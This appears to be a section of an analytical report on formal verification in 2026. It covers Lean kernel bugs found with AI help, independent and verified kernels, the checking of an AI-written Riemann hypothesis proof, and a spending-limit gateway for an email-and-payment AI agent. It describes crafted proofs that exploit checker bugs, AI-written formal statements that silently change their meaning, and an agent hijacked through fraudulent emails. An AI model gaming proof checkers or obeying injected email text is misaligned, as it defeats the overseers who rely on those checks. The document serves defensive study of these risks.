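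In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately used the same feature of subtraction to alter Goldbach's conjecture, which is still open and says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy his altered version for every even number from 6 upwards. A public checking service ran six kernels on his proof, and all six accepted it. He then tested 999,998 even numbers, and 3 + 3 equalled only one of them, 6.

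An error in the other direction is less dangerous. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude zero. The statement is therefore false and has no valid proof, so the error shows up when somebody tries to prove it.

How much a person has to read to check a formal statement depends on the definitions it uses. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system has proved, relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. As of mid-November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. For about 38 of 290 mathematical results that OpenAI released with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

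An English explanation of a proof can also be misleading. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written argument about the equations of fluid flow with the accompanying Lean proof, and concludes that the two do not correspond. A formal proof of a correct statement is valid even if the accompanying text is wrong, but an engineer may use the text to decide what can safely change. If the bound on outages depends on reliable repairs according to the text, but on "continue" being blocked in the formal proof, the engineer may unblock "continue" and lose the guarantee.

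### Kernel bugs found in 2026

For years, people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel. In the summer of 2026 they found several within weeks, mostly with the help of AI.

The best-known error came to light on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check one argument inside a certain kind of nested data type. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

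Kumar's proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language. Nanoda checked the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug let this particular argument through. Its developers had fixed that bug a week before the report about Lean, but Kumar had used an older version. A third kernel, lean4lean, had copied its handling of such data types from the official kernel, so it had the same bug as Lean. This shared bug resembles the shared faults in Knight and Leveson's student programs, except that here the common cause is known. A second kernel should be up to date and not reuse the first one's code.

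| Fixed in | Found by | Flaw | Would nanoda have caught it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | a hostile program running in the same process could trick the kernel | not needed if the proof is exported first |
| July | Ramana Kumar, with AI | unchecked argument in a nested data type | yes, but not the older version |
| August | Daniel Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | answers about equality depended on the order of the questions | yes |
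| August | the same | faulty test of whether an expression is a proposition | no, it accepted the bogus proof |
| August | the same | overflowing counter corrupted the computer's memory | yes, it doesn't use the faulty code |

The equality bug came from a shortcut meant to avoid repeating tests. The kernel's test can confirm that a = b and b = c but fail to confirm that a = c. Because the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal, it would accept a = c if it had already confirmed the other two equalities and reject it otherwise. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains how a crafted input turned this inconsistency into a contradiction. The kernel now stores only the result for each pair. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) adds that older versions of GMP, an outside library for very large numbers, could also make Lean unsound in rare cases.

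All three August bugs needed a deliberately constructed input. They would hardly affect a mathematician checking her own work, but they matter to anyone who accepts proofs from strangers or from an AI trained to get proofs accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) makes a similar point about Hulin's bug, which requires hostile code to run alongside the kernel. The comparator tool prevents this by exporting the proof as plain data and checking it in a separate process.

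Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, is more critical in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), where he argues that Lean's kernel does too much. He would keep only a few basic rules in a kernel and use them to build features such as nested data types outside it, where a mistake can't cause a contradiction. He also knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. He recommends the proof assistants HOL Light and HOL4, or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

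His point about small kernels is good, though moving a large project to another proof assistant takes a lot of work. His point about second checkers looks weaker since August. Nanoda rejects both exploits of the equality bug, and de Moura reports that it also caught an earlier batch of bugs Selsam had found. But those tests used known exploits, and nanoda accepted one of the August proofs, so a second kernel reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

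### Kernels with a proof of their own

A stronger remedy is to prove a kernel correct. Breitner started on this on 30 July, soon after the Collatz report, and the result is con-leche, a Lean kernel written in Lean. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the AI system Claude wrote both the program and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so the kernel cannot accept a proof of a contradiction as long as set theory is consistent. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads.

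The proof covers con-leche's code but not the compiler that turns the code into a running program. Breitner therefore also used AI to translate the kernel into Rust and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. This version, con-ron, uses a different compiler, so the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both versions.

This is somewhat circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. If the proof happened to rely on a bug in that kernel, con-leche might be unsound too. But the proof is a single one that never changes, so any number of other kernels can check it, and people need to read only its final theorem and definitions.

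### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis put all of this to use. The formal statement was already public, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it 20 months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib. Under this statement, every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement also excludes the input 1, where the function has no value in ordinary mathematics but Lean has to assign one.

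| Question | Who or what checked it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the statement mean the Riemann hypothesis? | experts in number theory and Lean | yes |
| Does the code compile? | dozens of people, on their own machines | no errors in 175,187 files |
| Did anyone alter Mathlib? | comparison of 8,322 files with the official copies | identical |
| Does the proof assume anything extra? | Lean's axiom list | only the three standard axioms |
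| Does it prove the approved statement? | comparator and con-leche, separately | yes |
| Is every step valid? | the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, con-ron and others | yes |

To compare the statements, the Lean and Mathlib communities wrote a separate file containing the approved statement and importing only Mathlib. Two tools then confirmed that the proved theorem matches it, including all the definitions behind it. Sutherland lists 51,692 declarations (definitions and theorems) in the exported version of the statement file and about 1.47 million in the whole proof. The kernels worked on an exported copy, so hostile code in the source files could not have interfered with them.

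Some of the first runs ended without a verdict. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean declined the proof because it contained a data type they did not support, but a newer version of con-leche accepted it. Lean4lean reached its time limit on five files and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit. An automatic pipeline should record such results as "not checked yet", not as rejections or acceptances.

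Sutherland ran his checks with an AI agent, Claude Code. Nobody has to trust the agent, because he published the exported proof, the logs and the commands for repeating the main checks. His page dates from the evening of 20 November, when the official kernel was still checking the exported copy. The communities confirmed in a statement the next day that the kernel had finished and accepted the proof.

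Anyone who receives a formal safety proof can follow the same procedure on a smaller scale by rechecking the exported proof with at least one more kernel, listing the axioms, and having someone who knows the system read the final statement and every definition it uses. The command `lake check --paranoid`, which Lean has included since October 2026, runs the official kernel and four others in a sandbox.

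### When an AI produces proofs in volume

A rare checker bug matters more as the number of attempts grows. If one attempt in a million triggers the bug by accident, a team that submits ten proofs can ignore it, but a generator that makes a million attempts has a 63% chance of triggering it at least once. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to, but the bugs of 2026 show that current models can do it when asked. Kernels therefore need to withstand hostile input, even from a generator that has shown no sign of producing it.

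Large proofs are also hard to check independently. Repeating the checks on the Riemann proof takes roughly 100 gigabytes of memory. De Moura reports that one Lean project has more than 50 million lines and that people have proposed libraries of over a billion. Independent kernels can't yet handle projects this large because they reread the entire exported proof every time. The developers are working on more compact files and on rechecking only the parts that changed. Until those exist, a team that wants an independent check has a reason to keep its proofs short.

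People's reading time is even harder to expand. If an AI writes a new theorem for each of a thousand systems, somebody has to read a thousand statements. It is better to prove one general theorem, such as "if this function accepts a model and a list of numbers, no policy exceeds the limit", which people need to read only once. The AI then supplies only data for each system, and reviewers can spend their time on the model and the label "outage". Chatterjee and colleagues' verified checker for finite models already works this way.

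A large body of proofs can also make software look safer than it is. kirancodes.me's *log who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. Testing still found bugs, one in a part that had no specification and one in Lean's runtime, the code that supports every running Lean program. The proofs were valid, but they covered neither part. Users would have learned more about the remaining risk from a list of the components without a theorem than from the number of theorems.

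## Which systems are within reach, and at what cost

Until recently, formal proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. The standard example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers proved that its code does exactly what its specification requires for every input. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that the code has only about 8,700 lines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts the work at 20 person-years, which works out to about half a working day per line.

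### Proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic and the startup Theorem have since used the AI system Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They took the properties from existing fuzz tests, short programs that feed random data to a library and report any crash. A fuzz test can try a billion inputs and still miss the one that causes a crash, so the team turned each test into a theorem:

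1. They compiled the test and the library together into machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design.
2. They stated that, for every input under 64 megabytes, this code exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion.
3. Claude wrote a proof in the language of Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean.
4. Rocq's kernel checked the proof.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Anthropic's project covered 239 tests and took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Anthropic's post names 15 authors. If all 15 worked full time for four weeks, the project took about 1.4 person-years, not counting earlier work on tools.

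This is much less than seL4 took, but the property is also much weaker. An image library that returned a black picture for every file would pass, because it would never crash. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people mean very different things by "formally verified". In this project it means that a single-threaded program with no dynamic linking and a fixed amount of memory won't crash on a modeled RISC-V processor with a modeled Linux. The proofs don't cover faulty hardware.

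Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, an XML parser. When Claude had to repair a library to complete the proof, the theorem covers only the repaired version, and the old version still has the bug.

Most servers don't use RISC-V either, and the same source code compiles to different instructions for another processor. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published proof about a complete Linux program for the far more common x86 processors. AI models did much of the work with guidance from experts. x86 instructions are notably harder to model than RISC-V ones, but Leip still prefers verifying machine code to verifying source code, because the proof then doesn't depend on the compiler.

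In the Anthropic project, Claude also proved some stronger properties. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows the published standard for its data format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matches a formal description of Python's behaviour. The team then ran 1.7 million random programs on both the interpreter and the real Python. The outputs agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so differences were all due to known edge cases. So a formal description of a programming language needs to be tested against the real language, as an environment model needs to be tested against its environment, even though people designed and documented the language.

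### Finding proofs, writing models and reviewing both

AI has reduced the work of finding proofs more than any other part of formal verification. Kleppmann (2025) expected this in *Prediction*, because a proof checker rejects any invalid attempt. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an earlier stage, when Claude could finish many hard steps of a proof but needed an expert to manage the project.

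By the summer of 2026, an AI system could complete a large formalisation with little human direction. In *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, Traytel (2026) describes asking Claude to formalise a financial mathematics paper, with prompts that mostly encouraged it to keep going. In three weeks, on a consumer subscription, Claude wrote more than 100,000 lines and finished the Isabelle proof. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one formal-methods specialist with similar subscriptions took five weeks to get from an application to a chip design ready for manufacture, with some degree of verification at every layer. The paper doesn't claim that other people could do the same.

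Traytel chose a field he knew almost nothing about and says he is not qualified to discuss the mathematics. He could get the proof without understanding the subject, but someone who understands it has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper.

The more proofs can share a model, the less work it takes per proof. Describing the RISC-V processor takes a lot of work, but the same description was used for all 239 tests and will also do for the next thousand. The update agent's table of probabilities applies to only one kind of server, and someone has to measure the probabilities again when the disks change.

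AI can draft models quickly, but the SysMoBench scores showed that a draft can parse without matching the real system. For proofs about code, Tolmach and Klaus prefer a translator that follows fixed rules. Correcting a wrong rule once fixes every model the translator produces, whereas someone has to find a language model's misreadings one at a time. For models that can run, they also suggest giving the model and the original program the same random inputs and comparing the results, which takes little effort.

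Finding bugs with imperfect formal models now also takes very little effort. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, got 16 sets of bug fixes by telling Claude, in a couple of short prompts, to formalise a software library in Lean and TLA+.

There is much less evidence that reviewing has become faster. Suppose a project used to need seven weeks for proofs, two for models and one for review. If proofs now take a hundredth of the time and models take half, the project takes about two weeks. Review accounts for nearly half of that time, and speeding up proofs further would save almost no time.

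Tolmach and Klaus collect results showing that AI-written statements need careful review. One agent translated graduate-level statements into Lean. Its translations compiled in 89.5 per cent of cases but were faithful in only 60.5 per cent, so about a third of those that compiled had the wrong meaning. In another study, language models wrote specifications for Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. Some specifications accepted wrong outputs or rejected right ones, and AI judges missed a quarter of the failures.

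Some errors are hard to see even in one line. FaithformBench, a benchmark by Cornish and colleagues (2026), includes the false step "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51" (the correct value is 45). An AI system translated the step into Lean and declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem's assumption is impossible and any conclusion follows from it, including 51. All the specially trained systems in the test made silent changes of this kind, and those that were best at translating correct statements made the most.

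People haven't kept up with checking what AI systems produce. When OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 45 per cent came with Lean code. In mid-November, Xena noted that nobody had yet systematically run the tests that AI-written Lean code needs. Bug reports are also waiting for review. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* counts 23,019 possible vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview found in 281 projects. By 22 May 2026, outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726. Nobody outside Anthropic had reviewed the other 21,119, which Anthropic attributes to a lack of people.

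So far, the main way to save time has been to reduce the amount of review. "Exits normally" means the same thing in all 239 theorems, so a reviewer can read the definition once and then check only that each fuzz test exercises the right part of its library. A project that needs a new property for every system can't save time this way.

### From processors to people

Some environments come with a definition, while for others every part of the model is somebody's estimate.

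| Environment | Where the model comes from | What the proof usually leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program with one thread | processor manual, operating system's documentation | hardware faults, other programs that interfere |
| Program with many threads | the same, with rules for the order in which threads see each other's changes | the same |
| Chip | circuit design | manufacturing defects, heat, radiation |
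| Controlled physical process | laws of physics, measurements | worn parts, broken sensors, disturbances outside the assumed range |
| People and organisations | surveys, past behaviour, guesses | most of what they might do |

Multithreaded programs are difficult to verify because the modeler has to make many decisions before starting a proof, and each decision changes the theorem to be proved. For a queue that several threads share, Tolmach and Klaus ask whether memory can run out, which operations other threads can interrupt, and whether to prove that nothing crashes, that items come out in order, or that no thread waits forever.

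Size also matters. The verified checker for Markov decision processes handles about a million states, and certificates for neural controllers cover two to four variables. For ordinary software, Strange Attractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* considers widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines the lower-risk investment, provided there is a concrete plan to get people to adopt the verified code. Adoption matters because a proof doesn't protect people who run another version.

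### The objection that the world is not a formal system

For the last two rows of the table, the quality of the model limits what a proof can guarantee. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this limit makes strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats unrealistic in the near term.

A proof is about symbols, so it cannot by itself guarantee what a physical system will do. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified the software of the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that the program would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the lander would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk. On these figures, about 40 per cent of the missions would still have failed even if verification had prevented every software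 failure.

For many threats, nobody has a model to start from. Dickson says that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, chosen for its simplicity. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a DNA sequence harmless would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

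Even with a perfect model of a system, we need to know its starting state. Scientists at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain in the same detail would produce about 1.4 million petabytes.

Dickson also asks why no such proofs exist already. A proof that a self-driving car can't crash would be worth a fortune, and companies have spent heavily on making these cars safe. They use formal methods, but the results are about the car's simplified model of the road. Dickson insists that engineers' estimates of how often a car or a bridge will fail are not guarantees.

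Dalrymple and colleagues want strong guarantees rather than good estimates, partly because an AI system may face, or be, an adversary. The missing tie-break in Aguilar Martín's game experiments showed that a low average error is little protection against a skilled opponent. The objection is therefore strongest in the cases the proposals were meant for.

### Wide margins and narrow promises

A safety proof has to cover everything that could happen, not predict what will, so a crude model is sometimes enough. For example, suppose a water tank has a 3-kilowatt heater and a separate switch that checks the temperature once a minute and cuts the power at 60°C. The tank always holds between 50 and 100 litres, but the exact amount is unknown. Even with only 50 litres, the heater can warm the water by at most 0.86 degrees a minute, so the water never gets above 60.9°C. Proving this requires no precise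 measurement of the initial state and no simulation of molecules. The bound holds whatever software controls the heater and however much heat escapes, provided that the water heats evenly and that the thermometer and the switch work.

So Dickson is wrong that a guarantee requires an exact simulation. But wide margins help only if the worst case within them is still acceptable. For an unknown virus, the margins would have to cover everything from harmless to deadly, so the upper bound on the probability of harm would be 1.

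Another reply is that the proposals are often narrower than Dickson suggests. A reader who answered his essay on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research, accepted some of his criticism of Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), but objected that he had replaced modest proposals with impossible ones. The reader quotes examples such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens. Proving the second requires a list of forbidden sequences and a program that checks every order against it, but no model of the human body.

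The reader is right about this example, although Dickson didn't invent the broader version. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss keeping the risk of harmful uses of a sequence below a bound, which requires a model of harm. The narrow version also has obvious gaps. The list can't include a virus that nobody has thought of, and a customer could order short pieces from several machines and join them.

Like Ammann, Dickson asks how buyers can know that a proof applies to the machine they have. This is easier with software that the buyer runs, since a computer can compare the installed file with the verified one byte by byte. It remains a problem for an AI system that someone else runs and the buyer uses over the internet.

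Since 2025 the discussion has moved towards proofs about the software around an AI system. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends formal verification for the infrastructure in which AI agents run, because agents may look for weaknesses there and people can't watch everything the agents do. It says proofs can't remove every risk, but predicts that they will secure a large part of the vulnerable components. ARIA's move into cybersecurity has the same rationale. Dickson himself thinks it worthwhile to verify the code of powerful AI systems. Hatfield-Dodds also likes verified software, but says it can't replace work on AI safety, and that a plan to build it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

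Dickson expected AI to help with theorem proving, but to help little with building models until it was far more capable than people. He was right about proofs, but systems like Specula show that models of software have become cheaper to build sooner than he expected. His main concern, though, was biology and human behaviour, and results from 2025 and 2026 in those areas give little reason to disagree with him.

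### An agent with email and a payment account

Suppose someone lets an AI agent read and answer email and pay bills from a bank account, and wants proof that it will do no harm. An environment model for this property would have to include:

- who writes to the agent, including fraudsters who change their messages when one fails
- which invoices are genuine
- what recipients will understand, believe and do after reading the agent's emails
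- what the owner would regard as harm, from a missed rent payment to an offended client or a leaked medical letter

Nobody has data for most of this. If the model lets people do anything at all, as Dalrymple and colleagues advise for human behaviour, a recipient can respond to any email by sending his savings to a stranger, and the worst-case probability of harm is 1 for every agent that sends any email. Putting probabilities on people's reactions would lower that number, but the probabilities would come from past fraud, and fraudsters adapt, so Dickson is right about this property.

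A narrower property avoids the problem: the agent never pays out more than £200 in a day, and pays only people whom the owner has approved. To enforce it, the owner puts a small program, a gateway, between the agent and the bank. Only the gateway has the bank password. In Python, with amounts in whole pounds, its main function could be:

```
def pay(payee, amount):
    global spent
    if payee not in approved or amount <= 0 or spent + amount > 200:
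        return "refused"
    spent = spent + amount
    bank.send(payee, amount)
```

The proof is short. The variable `spent` starts each day at 0. A refused payment doesn't change it, and an accepted one leaves it at 200 or less, so it never exceeds 200. The function records each payment before sending it, so the bank never receives orders totalling more than `spent`. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent behaves, so it holds whether the agent is careful, confused or controlled by a fraudster through cleverly written emails. If the owner reads the bank statement once a week, the most the agent can misspend before anyone notices is £1,400.

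An attempt to prove the property would fail if the code contained either of two small mistakes, while ordinary tests might never try the values that expose them. The first mistake is leaving out the check `amount <= 0`. The agent could then request a payment of minus £1,000, which would reduce `spent` to −1,000 and let the gateway accept a payment of £1,200. The second is allowing amounts to be floating-point numbers, because the agent could then submit the special value "not a number". Every comparison with this value is false, so the gateway would accept it and `spent` would also become "not a number". After that, the gateway would not reject any payment to an approved person for exceeding the limit.

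The proof also depends on things outside the function. If the gateway handles two requests at once when `spent` is 150, both may pass the test before either is recorded, and £250 goes out. Either the gateway must handle one request at a time, or somebody must do the harder proof for threads. If the bank's answer is lost and the gateway sends the order again, the bank may pay twice. The owner has to trust the bank's assurance that it executes an order with a given reference number only once.

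The owner has to settle other questions, such as whether the daily limit covers a calendar day or any 24-hour period. If the count resets at midnight, the agent can pay £200 at 23:59 and another £200 two minutes later without breaking the limit for either day, but an owner who meant any 24 hours would object. New payees are also a risk, because the agent might pass on a convincing but fraudulent email asking the owner to approve a new account for the landlord. The owner should confirm such a change by telephone, using a number that didn't come from the email.

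The gateway can also restrict emails, as long as the rule depends on events and not on what the emails mean. For example, `G (read_private -> G !send_outside)` says that once the agent has opened a private folder, it never again sends an email to anyone but the owner. In practice, the rule would apply to one session, after which the agent starts again with an empty memory. The gateway can enforce this rule without interpreting the text of any email. It can't check whether a message to a client is true, so no proof about the gateway covers the truth of messages.

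Developers have already proved properties of about this size for real payment systems. Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes one such proof for a blockchain, a payment network that many computers run together. The network accepts a transaction before carrying it out, and the sender may spend the money in between. Category Labs proved that every accepted transaction can still pay at least its fees. The proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when AI agents were much less help. It covers a model of the system, so showing that the code matches the model requires separate evidence.

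An agent that is blocked from making bad payments may still fail at its task. If the rent is £900, a limit of £200 a day stops the agent from paying it, and the owner may lose the flat. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, cites an experiment with transaction agents in which blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to complete tasks safely. The survey also finds that monitoring agents while they run is the only approach with demonstrated use in production, and that its guarantees cover one or a few steps. The gateway's limit covers a whole day only because the gateway keeps a running total.

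At seL4's rate of half a day per line, verifying a 100-line gateway would take about 50 working days. An AI system could probably find the proof with a small fraction of that effort. The owner would still have to decide what happens at midnight, who may approve a payee and how to pay the rent, and those decisions would take as long as before.
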